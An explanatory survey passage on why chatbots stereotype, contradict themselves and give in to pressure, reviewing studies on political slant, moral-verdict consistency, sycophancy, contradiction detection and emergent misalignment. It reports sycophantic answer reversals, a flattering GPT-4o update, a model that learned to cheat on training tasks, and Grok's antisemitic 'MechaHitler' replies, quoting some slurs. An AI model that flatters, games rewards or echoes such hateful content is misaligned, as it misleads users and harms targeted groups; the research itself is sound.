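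Group membership may also affect a chatbot's moral verdicts. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five frontier models in April 2026 on ten moral cases, each in three versions that differed only in a detail such as a person's race, religion or occupation. DeepSeek-V3.1's verdict varied between versions in three of the ten cases, GPT-5.5's and Qwen3.5's in two each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's and Gemini 3 Flash's in one each. With reasoning mode switched on, each model's verdict varied in only one case.

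The experiment used only ten cases, so GPT-5.5's improvement of ten percentage points amounts to a single case. Some variation would occur anyway, since rewording alone changed the verdict of GPT-5.5 and Gemini in one pair out of ten. Madur's measure also doesn't show which group got the harsher verdict. These results justify a larger experiment but support few conclusions on their own.

### Political slant

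Researchers usually test a chatbot for political slant by giving it a questionnaire. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. All six leaned left on all three. Each model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57% to 63% of 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, and on 70% to 77% of the 500 that divide the parties most.

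A model that always picks the first option on a questionnaire can appear to have political views. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) removes this effect by shuffling the options. The larger models it tested still tended towards the libertarian left (left on economics and permissive on social questions), but the paper warns against concluding that every model has a stable ideology.

The lean also appears in freer conversation. In the multi-turn role-playing scenarios of *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal). Grok, the eighth, averaged slightly to the right, but its scores varied too much to distinguish that average from zero. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (November 2026) examines which arguments models include in open-ended answers, which they put first and which they develop most.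 All eight models it tested leaned towards the libertarian left on all three measures, though some only slightly. On economic questions, Grok 4 opened with the left-wing side 52.3% of the time and GPT-4o 61.1%.

Törnberg and Schimmel then added one sentence in which the person asking identified as a conservative Republican. On the 500 partisan items, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, to between 14% and 43%. When the person identified as a progressive Democrat instead, the share changed much less, to between 85% and 93%. They attribute the shifts to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or its earlier position. They suggest that the models' default lean toward Democrats is partly sycophancy too, because the models treat an anonymous questioner as a left-leaning academic. When asked which answer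 the default questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time.

The shift is hard to dispute, but the reason for the default lean is less certain. A model might give the Democratic answer both because it rates that answer as correct and because it predicts that the questioner wants it. Whatever the reason, a conservative who mentions her politics may never see the slant that the questionnaires measure.

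It is also unclear what a score of zero would mean. The midpoint between Democrats and Republicans is not neutral in France, and on a factual question one party may be right. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine models and 24 issues, most of which earlier research had not examined. DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government, while the other models mostly took the opposite position. Changing the language of the question was the most effective of the methods tried for shifting a model's stance.

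### Persian and English

The language of a question can also affect how a chatbot handles prejudice. In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, the Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that fights antisemitism, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the same questions in English and Persian, repeating each question ten times. The League reported in *Lost in Translation* (July 2026) that all four chatbots were less willing to name and reject antisemitism in Persian. Asked in English whether American behavior towards Iran had been "Jewlike", Gemini called the word antisemitic, but in Persian it usually discussed national interests instead. Grok's English answers rejected the idea that President Trump was a puppet of the Jews, while one Persian answer said only that he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense".

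Other differences were gaps in knowledge. Some Persian answers treated the war as hypothetical, and ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in English but none in Persian.

The examples are striking, but ADL gives no scores, so the size of the gap is unknown. Gemini translated the Persian replies into English, and a native speaker checked only a random sample of 20 and some key passages. The report describes eight questions, which would make 640 replies, but there were probably ten, because it gives a total of 800 and quotes a "Prompt 10". Some questions are also not equivalent in the two languages. The Persian word for "Jewlike" is a common insult that speakers use without much thought, while the English word is rare and immediately sounds like a slur. The difference in how up to date the replies were is easier to interpret, since whether a war has started does not depend on the language.

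### What would an unbiased reply be?

Paired tests seem to be based on the idea that the two replies should be the same. *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (2023) calls this counterfactual fairness. For example, switching the user's gender should not change how the chatbot responds. This is stricter than Liu and colleagues' definition, which only compares averages. A chatbot that is curt with women who ask about cars and equally curt with men who ask about cooking could pass a test of averages while stereotyping both groups. Kondapally and colleagues therefore also average the size of the gap within each pair, ignoring its direction, so that opposite biases can't cancel out.

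Identical replies can still serve people unequally. For example, a page of dense legal English is useless to a tenant who is still learning the language. Someone who cares about equal outcomes would want that tenant to get a simpler reply than a lawyer gets. But outcomes are rarely known. Eloundou and colleagues had over a million real messages and still could not determine how differences between replies affected users' lives.

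Others would go further and have the chatbot adapt to the user wherever this makes the reply more useful. In Eloundou and colleagues' tests, the models sometimes recommended Asian restaurants to people with Asian-sounding names. Such adaptation may please more users on average. The objection is that a name is an unreliable guide to who someone is, and even less reliable as a guide to what they want to eat.

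A chatbot could avoid much of this dispute by adapting to what users say they need, not to what their group supposedly needs. It should use short sentences for a tenant who mentions that she is learning English, but not for one who merely has a foreign name. Both should get equally accurate answers. This rule is less helpful in politics. Someone who introduces herself as a conservative Republican has stated something relevant, and one could argue that a chatbot should deliberately adapt to her values, but she may have asked because she wanted to know what it tells everyone else.

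## Inconsistent replies

Even a chatbot that treats all its users alike is unreliable if its replies contradict each other. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson et al., 2020) reproduces a conversation in which a chatbot said, "I am a stay at home mom." When the user asked how many kids it had, it replied that it didn't have any yet but planned to get married soon.

A chatbot contradicts itself when it says something that cannot be true together with something it said earlier. Chatbots can also be inconsistent across conversations, for example by answering the same question differently when it is worded differently. One may answer "Canberra" to "What is Australia's capital?" and "Sydney" to "Which city is the capital of Australia?" Value inconsistency means giving incompatible moral or political judgements on cases that don't differ in any relevant way, such as condemning a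 husband who reads his wife's messages but excusing a wife who reads her husband's. A chatbot may also replace a correct answer with a wrong one because the user pushed back, for example by writing "Are you sure?"

These failures overlap. A moral verdict that depends on the wording of the question is also a value inconsistency, and a chatbot that reverses itself under pressure makes two incompatible statements in one conversation. But they need different tests, because a reader can find a self-contradiction in a single transcript but has to ask a question in more than one way to see whether the answer depends on the wording.

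A chatbot that changes its answer is not inconsistent if it gives a reason that bears on the question. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) counts two claims as contradictory only if they concern the same thing under the same conditions, cannot both be true, and both still stand at the end of the answer. A chatbot that writes "I said the shop closes at six, but the page you sent says seven" has withdrawn its first claim. One that writes only "You're right, I apologize" has also withdrawn a claim, but it is still inconsistent because it gives no such reason.

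*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes giving way to pressure from responding to evidence. In its example, a team leader suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the chatbot says that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. If the team leader replies "I need you to take my side" and the chatbot then calls the delay deliberate, it has given way to pressure. If the team leader instead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits the delay was deliberate, the chatbot should change its verdict.

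A chatbot can fit its replies to the situation without being inconsistent. It can recommend aspirin to one adult and warn against it when another adult takes blood thinners. It can explain death to a child in simpler words than to a medical student, as long as the two explanations are compatible. People disagree about which differences between cases are relevant, so they will also disagree about whether some replies show inconsistent values.

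### Catching self-contradictions

Nie and colleagues wanted a program that could find contradictions. They gave crowdworkers snippets of conversations between people and asked them to add one or two messages so that the last one contradicted something earlier. This produced 17,713 contradictory dialogues. Three other people all confirmed the contradiction in 4,121 of them. The 17,713 dialogues and an equal number without contradictions make up a dataset called DECODE.

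The detector is a neural network, *f*, that reads two messages and estimates the probability that they contradict each other. To judge the latest message, *u*ₙ, it pairs that message with each earlier message *u*ᵢ by the same speaker and keeps the highest score:

contradiction score = max f(uᵢ, uₙ)

In the conversation about the stay-at-home mom, the claim to have no kids might score 0.03 when paired with "What do you do for a living?" and 0.95 when paired with "I am a stay at home mom." The maximum is 0.95, above the threshold of 0.5, so the detector flags the message. Averaging the scores would hide the contradiction in a long conversation, where most pairs don't contradict each other.

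A detector that compares pairs of messages can miss contradictions that depend on the other speaker's words. If a user asks "Do you have a dog?" and the chatbot says "Yes", a later claim never to have owned a pet contradicts that answer, but not the word "Yes" on its own. On 764 dialogues between people and chatbots, half of them ending in a contradiction, the pairwise detector was still right 84.69% of the time, compared with 70.03% for a detector that read the whole dialogue at once. The whole-dialogue detector did better on the crowdworkers' dialogues, but probably because it had learned what invented contradictions sound like. When Nie and colleagues deleted the messages that the last one contradicted, it still reported a contradiction about two-thirds of the time.

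An accuracy of 84.69% sounds adequate, but contradictions are much rarer in whole conversations than in a test set where they end half the dialogues. Nie and colleagues also ran the detector on the recorded conversations, with 8,933 chatbot messages of which people had marked 381 as contradictions. It caught 74.28% of these (its recall), and 23.94% of the messages it flagged were real contradictions (its precision). These percentages imply roughly the following counts:

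| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contradiction** | 283 | 98 | 381 |
| **No contradiction** | 899 | 7,653 | 8,552 |
| **Total** | 1,182 | 7,751 | 8,933 |

The detector raised about three false alarms for every contradiction it caught, because it wrongly flagged 10.5% of consistent messages and these outnumbered contradictions by 22 to one. It classified 88.8% of all messages correctly, whereas a program that never flagged anything would have scored about 95.7%. The detector is more helpful for comparing chatbots, because its average score for each one correlated well (0.81) with the contradiction rate that people found.

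The 381 contradictions amount to 4.3% of the messages, but this is not the rate in ordinary use, because Nie and colleagues told some workers to try to make the chatbots contradict themselves. Their much higher figure for BlenderBot, 38.3% with beam search, needs even more caution because it describes situations where BlenderBot was already prone to fail. They had it write new replies at selected points in old conversations, and at half of these points its original reply had been a contradiction.

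The same experiment tested whether the detector could prevent contradictions. When BlenderBot sampled its replies, human judges found contradictions in 31.8% of them. Using the detector to choose among 40 sampled replies reduced this to 25.6%. The rate measured by the detector fell from 29.0% to 1.1%, so most of that apparent improvement came from replies whose contradictions the detector missed. With beam search, using the detector to choose among ten candidates lowered the human-judged rate from 38.3% to 32.0%. The candidates were often slight variations of one sentence, so there was little to choose from.

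### The same question in other words

Companion apps still have to keep their invented life stories consistent, but assistants such as ChatGPT mostly answer questions, and their answers can depend on the wording. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models more than 260,000 paraphrases of questions from six standard tests. The models' scores fell significantly, but their rankings stayed fairly stable.

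Scores can also stay level while many individual answers change. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. They used deterministic decoding, so random sampling can't explain the differences. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on short factual questions with the original wording, and 38.4% when the researchers took its most common result across all wordings. Yet the most common result differed from the original for 13.9% of the questions, with gains and losses almost exactly balanced, and at least one wording changed the result for 29.7%.

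Across all models and tests, the most common result among a question's paraphrases differed from the result for the original wording for up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting results. Small models had the highest rates. In grade-school mathematics, the smallest Qwen 3 model had conflicting results on 47.5% of problems, and GPT-4.1 on 15.0%. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent.

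These rates don't directly measure contradictions. Faghih and colleagues labeled each factual answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, so answering one wording and declining another counts as a conflict, although the two replies are compatible. Two different wrong answers count as agreement. Some paraphrases may also have changed the question. Human checkers found that 92% to 98% of the paraphrases, depending on the dataset, kept exactly the same meaning, but a single faulty one can make a whole set look inconsistent. The conclusions still held under a stricter check of the paraphrases.

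### Moral verdicts

Moral verdicts appear steadier. Madur's experiment also included ten reworded cases, and all five models gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine. Qwen3.5 did so on all ten, with or without reasoning. But with only ten pairs, each rate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran a far larger experiment on four older models, including GPT-4.1. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Small edits, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. This is no more than the models' ordinary variation when the researchers asked the same question again, so the result supports Madur's. Other changes had larger effects:

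- Retelling the story in the third person altered 27.3% of the verdicts.
- Asking for the explanation before the verdict altered 22.8%.
- Presenting the story without asking for a verdict or listing the possible ones altered 55.0%. The models then blamed the narrator in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% when they had to pick a verdict.

Some of these changes are defensible, because people describing their own quarrels may leave things out, and a reader might reasonably trust a first-person account less than a neutral one. The 55.0% is also partly an artifact, because another model had to sort free-form advice into five categories of blame, and two people who tried this on a sample agreed only 66.1% of the time. Changes caused by the order of verdict and explanation are harder to defend, since the order adds no information about the quarrel.

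The number of possible verdicts also affects how consistent they look. Madur's models had two options and van Nuenen and Sachdeva's had five, including "everyone is at fault" and "no one is at fault". Of the verdict changes caused by editing the stories, 42% did not alter whether the narrator was judged guilty or innocent, so a two-way verdict would have looked more stable. Verdicts also changed more often in unclear cases. Verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other person.

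Models can also contradict themselves when a two-way question is reversed. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families about 20 moral dilemmas. A model that answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" should answer "no" to "Do you oppose?" Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, endorsed a course of action 91 percentage points less often when that meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no", because it said "no" to nearly everything. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar lean towards "no" in the previous generation of models. When GPT-5.6 Luna answered with the labels A and B, it tended instead to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition.

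The moral views behind these answers were more stable. When Huang had the models rate each course of action on differently worded scales, their ratings varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 on a range from −1 to 1. Decisions the models wrote in their own words agreed closely with those ratings (median correlation 0.87). Testing with one yes/no question can therefore make a model's values look inconsistent when its view is fairly settled.

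Longer answers have given less reassuring results, at least for small models. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In the short format, a model picked one of two actions, and its choices showed which of 301 values it favored. In the long format, it was asked to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it preferred most. The two rankings of values correlated only weakly, and training on feedback or instructions improved the match modestly. But the order of arguments is an uncertain guide to values, particularly in small models that may not have followed the instruction well. Answers with five arguments also matched the longer ones poorly, which suggests the method is quite noisy.

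According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, Cheng and colleagues found that when models received opposing versions of the same quarrel from the Reddit forum, they affirmed both sides in nearly half of the cases. For example, a chatbot could tell each of two quarrelling flatmates that the other was wrong.

### Reversals under pressure

A chatbot that sides with whoever is asking may also abandon an answer when the user objects. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice mathematics questions and then replied nine times with the same message, either "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". Under "You are wrong", the accuracy of GPT-4.1 nano fell from 31.5% to 19.1% at its lowest point, and that of Gemini 1.5 Flash from 41.0% to 29.1%. "Are you sure?" lowered each model's accuracy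 by about five points. When the researchers merely repeated the question, Gemini's accuracy moved by at most 2.8 points, so the pressure had an effect beyond that of repetition.

Falling accuracy doesn't prove that a model defers to the user, however. Suppose that at each turn a correct answer becomes wrong with probability *p* and a wrong answer becomes correct with probability *q*. Accuracy then drifts towards

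q / (p + q)

wherever it started. If *p* is 10% and *q* is 5%, the limit is 33%. A model that starts at 60% gets worse and one that starts at 10% gets better, though both switch answers in the same way. He and colleagues saw accuracy rise on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, where GPT-4.1 nano started at about 10% and gained roughly two points.

Counting the changes themselves is more informative. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, depending on the model, and false counterclaims changed 15% to 34%. However, this count doesn't distinguish between a model correcting a mistake and a model giving in.

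Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used arithmetic problems to separate correcting a mistake from giving in to the user. They replayed each exchange with and without the user's objection to isolate its effect. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51 percentage points, largely because it recalculated. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more often, by 16.5 points. A single rate of changed answers would make Sonnet's self-correction look like a fault.

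Huang and Zhang also tested 11 frontier models on 240 short moral stories and found that how easily a model was swayed depended on the kind of objection. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge that named no alternative. Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13.1 and 21.7 points. Neither objection had much effect on Claude Opus 5. Across the models, susceptibility rankings for the two kinds of objection were practically unrelated, so a test based on "Are you sure?" is a poor guide to which models will yield to a stated opinion.

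Pressure had by far the greatest effect on verdicts that already varied when the model judged the same story repeatedly, but it could also change verdicts that had been consistent. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 21 times out of 21 that it was acceptable to pour water on an open wound to clean it, then changed its verdict to "wrong" after one sentence of disagreement.

In real conversations, users also plead, complain and try again. Pulipaka and colleagues imitated this with a simulated user that adapted to the chatbot's answers over five messages. They tested eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. A language model judged the transcripts. On average, the chatbots abandoned a supported position without good reason in 33% of the scenarios (range 14% to 46%). The scenarios were harder than everyday conversation, since the researchers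 built each one twice and preferred the version on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, failed.

An instruction to prioritize accuracy cut the average from 33% to 5%, so a model's firmness can depend on its system prompt. The instruction also made the chatbots colder. In a separate set of 110 scenarios about users' feelings and choices, Gemini 3.8 Flash responded inadequately in 41.8% of cases with the instruction, compared with 5.5% without it.

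The judge never found a chatbot refusing to update its position when the evidence called for it. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), however, reports that models often failed to update their answers to questions about videos. When a new clue ruled out a model's previous answer, four frontier models repeated that answer 14.7% to 29.4% of the time, and 14 open models did so 29.0% to 65.0% of the time. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the gap. In the conversations, the user presented the new evidence openly, while in the video test the model had to work out for itself that the clue excluded its answer, so a chatbot that yields too easily to users can still miss evidence against its own answer.

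A chatbot's change of view after a long argument is harder to interpret. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models discuss moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. After a debate with another model, GPT-5's stated belief shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9%. Some of these shifts may have been responses to good arguments. But when the other model tried to persuade GPT-5, appeals to the opinions of prominent people changed its position almost as often as factual information did (64.4% of cases compared with 72.7%).

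## Why chatbots speak this way

Chatbots insult people, stereotype them, contradict themselves and give in to pressure for different reasons, some much better supported by evidence than others. The simplest and best-supported reason is that language models learn to imitate what people have written, which includes a lot of abuse.

### Imitation of abuse

A model trained on Reddit should be roughly as offensive as Reddit, and DialoGPT seems to be. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) gave several chatbots 500 Reddit threads that ended in an offensive comment. A classifier labeled 29.6% of DialoGPT's replies offensive, compared with 29.8% of Reddit users' own replies in a similar set of threads. The true rates probably differ more, because the classifier was unreliable on DialoGPT's replies. When people judged a different sample, they found both DialoGPT and GPT-3 less offensive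 than the Reddit users.

DialoGPT's training data account for a good part of its offensiveness. When Baheti and colleagues trained the model further on Reddit replies that their classifier labelled safe, the share of offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%. They used the same classifier to select the training data and measure the result, which may exaggerate the improvement. But human judges also found a drop, from 26.0% to 18.4%, in a version trained on replies that were both safe and neutral towards the previous comment.

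Imitation can also produce biased replies when the training data contains no hostile sentences. If most engineers in the data are men, "he" becomes the more likely pronoun in a story about an engineer. Imitation is also the most plausible source of the dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found, because no developer would have wanted it. It explains less well whom the chatbots insult. Reddit users offended demographic groups as well as individuals, whereas DialoGPT and GPT-3 mostly made personal attacks, though they also often targeted women.

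### Many speakers, no biography

The people who wrote the training data had different families, jobs and opinions. A model that has learned from all of them has no life story of its own, so it may contradict itself.

Suppose that 60% of the answers to "Do you have children?" in the training data are no and 40% are yes, and that a chatbot has learned these proportions exactly. If a user asks it the question in two separate conversations and it samples its answer each time, the two answers will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Over ten conversations, it has less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer throughout. Each answer could have come from a truthful person. Better imitation wouldn't make the chatbot more consistent, because it already imitates the data perfectly.

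In general, if a share *p* of people answer yes, two independent answers disagree with probability

2 × p × (1 − p)

If a chatbot samples each answer independently, in proportion to how often people give it, two of its answers to the same yes-or-no question will contradict each other 50% of the time when people are evenly divided and 9.5% of the time when 95% of them answer alike. The chatbot should therefore be least consistent about the things people differ on most, such as their families, tastes and moral views.

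Within one conversation, the chatbot's second answer depends on the first, which is part of its context. People seldom contradict themselves within a few messages, so a good model learns to repeat its earlier answer. If it does so 97% of the time, the contradiction rate falls from 48% to 3%. BlenderBot's context was short, and once the first answer dropped out of it, the second no longer depended on the first.

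Greedy search removes the randomness, but not the mixture of speakers. The most probable reply to "What do you do for a living?" may be that of a stay-at-home mother, and the most probable reply to "How many kids do you have?" may be that of a childless person. Each reply is a sensible guess about what somebody would say, but together they produce the contradiction that Nie and colleagues recorded.

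The arithmetic is certain, but it is not known how much of chatbots' actual inconsistency it explains. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, moral verdicts changed more often in unclear cases, as they would with a mixture of speakers, but any other kind of uncertainty would have the same effect.

Developers of current assistants fill most of the gap by training the model to present itself as an AI with a certain name and manner, but some gaps remain. In July 2025, users asked Grok 4, a new model from Elon Musk's company xAI, for its surname. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the model had no surname, so it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then instructed the model to represent "the identity you already know" and not one found on the web.

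### Who replies to an offensive comment

A chatbot also learns from the data which comments people agree with. Baheti and colleagues showed that Reddit users agree with offensive comments far more often than with harmless ones. Their dataset, ToxiChat, contains 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019. They picked half of the threads at random and the other half because a classifier rated the last comment offensive. In each half, 500 threads came from forums known for toxicity. They then used DialoGPT and GPT-3 to generate one reply each to every thread.

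Five crowdworkers read each thread and marked which comments were offensive. They also marked whether each comment agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards every comment before it. A comment counted as offensive or as agreeing if at least two of the five marked it that way.

Of human replies to offensive comments, 42% agreed with the comment, compared with only 13% of replies to safe comments. In 5 million other threads labeled by classifiers, agreement was also about three times as common after offensive comments. The pattern was weaker in DialoGPT and GPT-3, which were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. This tendency helps explain contextually offensive replies, which were a minority of the chatbots' offensive replies but not a negligible one.

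Baheti and colleagues guess that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly stay silent. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people read such a comment and 200 of them agree with it. If 6% of those 200 reply, but only 2% of the other 800 do, then 12 of the 28 replies (43%) agree with the comment, although only a fifth of its readers did. A language model trained on the thread learns only from those 28 replies, and a chatbot can't stay silent as the other 972 readers did, because it has to answer every message.

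The guess is reasonable but untested. The toxic forums may simply have many members who share the offensive views. Offensive comments also tend to state opinions, which are easier to agree with than questions.

The findings on the chatbots are also less solid than those on people. The crowdworkers often disagreed about a chatbot's stance (their agreement score was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), partly because about a quarter of DialoGPT's replies and an eighth of GPT-3's made little sense. Baheti and colleagues' prompt for GPT-3 also described the conversation as one between people on Reddit, so the model may have been imitating Reddit users when it agreed with offensive comments, and might not agree with them in other conversations.

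Before further training, DialoGPT agreed with 13.8% of the offensive comments in the 500 test threads. It agreed with 18.4% after training on safe replies, and with 9.0% after training on replies that were both safe and neutral. A classifier judged these replies and probably missed some of the agreement, but the comparison suggests that training a chatbot not to insult people doesn't also stop it from agreeing with those who do.

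BlenderBot fits this description. Two human judges found it the least offensive of four chatbots on 250 offensive threads. They judged 13.6% of its replies offensive, compared with 26.0% of DialoGPT's. BlenderBot was also the most agreeable, agreeing with 26.0% of the comments, often by saying "I know right?" DialoGPT agreed with 21.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Still, BlenderBot's training on polite and sympathetic conversations clearly hadn't taught it when not to agree with someone.

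ToxiChat also shows that removing bad words helps little. DialoGPT's developers had filtered its training data to exclude exchanges containing phrases from a blocklist. The model still wrote 179 offensive replies to the 2,000 threads, and only six of them (3.35%) contained a word or phrase from a list of 378 profanities. The other 173 offended without swearing, for example through a personal attack in ordinary words. By comparison, 39.59% of GPT-3's offensive replies and 66.47% of the Reddit users' contained profanity. GPT-3 wrote 389 offensive replies, so DialoGPT was less offensive overall. But the two models differ in size and in most of their training data, so the blocklist may explain little of that difference.

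### Feedback that rewards agreement

DialoGPT and BlenderBot agreed with users even though neither was trained on human feedback. In today's assistants, that training adds a second cause of agreement. A rater comparing two answers may prefer the one that confirms what the user already believes, and the training then makes such answers more likely. This is the usual explanation of sycophancy, and it could explain why some chatbots abandon correct answers under pressure, side with both parties in a quarrel, or shift towards the user's politics.

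A slight preference among raters can have a large effect. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the standard formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose A agrees with the user, B doesn't, and raters choose A 60% of the time. The formula fits this if A's score is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning then looks for answers with high scores, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point. If the training found the best possible balance between the two, it would multiply the odds of A against B by

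e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

With β at 0.1, this is about 58, so a model that began by giving the two answers equally often would end up agreeing with the user 98% of the time, although the raters preferred agreement only 60% of the time. In practice, training usually stops before reaching this point. Raters also reward accuracy, which works against agreement when the user is wrong and the raters notice the mistake.

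Some evidence supports both parts of this explanation. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's views, and sometimes choose a persuasive sycophantic answer over a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. The company later said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so it is unclear from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

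Feedback training doesn't always produce much sycophancy. Claude Opus 5, for example, hardly changed its position in response to objections. The outcome depends on what the raters reward. But people like warmth, which often comes with agreement. This may be why Pulipaka and colleagues' instruction to put accuracy first also made chatbots colder.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident and reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to give malicious answers to ordinary questions.

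Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that other groups soon got similar results with different data, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Data expressing unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also produced similar results.

Researchers at Anthropic found the effect in 2025 under more realistic conditions, where a model learned to cheat on its training tasks to collect the reward. According to the summary in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The broader misbehavior disappeared when the researchers gave the model documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and being bad.

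That last result supports a popular explanation that a model learns during pre-training to imitate many kinds of people, including villains. On this view, harmful examples are what a villain would write, so fine-tuning on them makes the model write more like one in everything it writes.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such characters inside four open models. They found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. By adjusting individual features, they could make well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or return misaligned models almost to normal. This is good evidence that the features influence behavior.

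Li and colleagues argue that the idea of an evil persona is misleading because the effect of harmful fine-tuning depends heavily on the training data. They collected 822 real requests that a chatbot could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they measured how far each request lay from the average training example in the numbers the network computes while reading. They then fine-tuned the models and had GPT-5.4 rate how evil the answers were. The closer a request was to the training data, the worse the answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and evil rating averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models without the harmful training. A model that was only instructed to play an evil character showed no such pattern.

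The correlation is less impressive than it looks because Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 requests, which removes much of the noise, and took their main figure from the layer of each network where the relationship was strongest. GPT-5.4's ratings also agreed only moderately with people's ratings (a correlation of 0.60).

But other studies support the general point. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the effect was broad but uneven, and they could use the network's internal state before the harmful training to predict which questions would get bad answers. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that six datasets gave the same model two distinct kinds of persona.

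The form of the training data matters as well as its content. When Li and colleagues converted advice into code, or code into advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful documents written by people did not reliably cause misalignment, but artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did. The training method can matter too. In an experiment described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), training a small set of added parameters on insecure code brought out the misaligned persona, but training all of the model's parameters on the same data did not.

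These results are compatible with a modest version of the persona explanation, in which fine-tuning strengthens tendencies the model already had, mainly in situations that resemble the new data. They show how a chatbot could become hateful without being trained on hatred. They do much less to explain the offensive replies users encounter, because most experimenters deliberately chose harmful data. In the most realistic experiment, ordinary safety training was enough to keep the model's chat behavior acceptable.

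### Provocation, instructions and Grok

The same trained model can be polite in one conversation and hateful in the next, because users and operators write most of its context. In the provocative conversations that Xu and colleagues collected, about 40% of messages were offensive, and people wrote two-thirds of those. Chatbots often copy words from the message they are answering, so an abusive message makes an abusive reply more likely. Xu and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on clean text could be especially vulnerable, because its training data contains no good answers to abuse.

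Grok's behavior in July 2025 shows how provocation and instructions can combine. Grok replies publicly when people mention it on X, Musk's social network. On July 8, it called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a thread in which Grok accused a woman in a screenshot of celebrating the deaths of white children in a flood. It pointed to the surname "Steinberg" on an account it had linked to her and added, "Every damn time, as they say." When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", meaning Jews, Grok named Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts also goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

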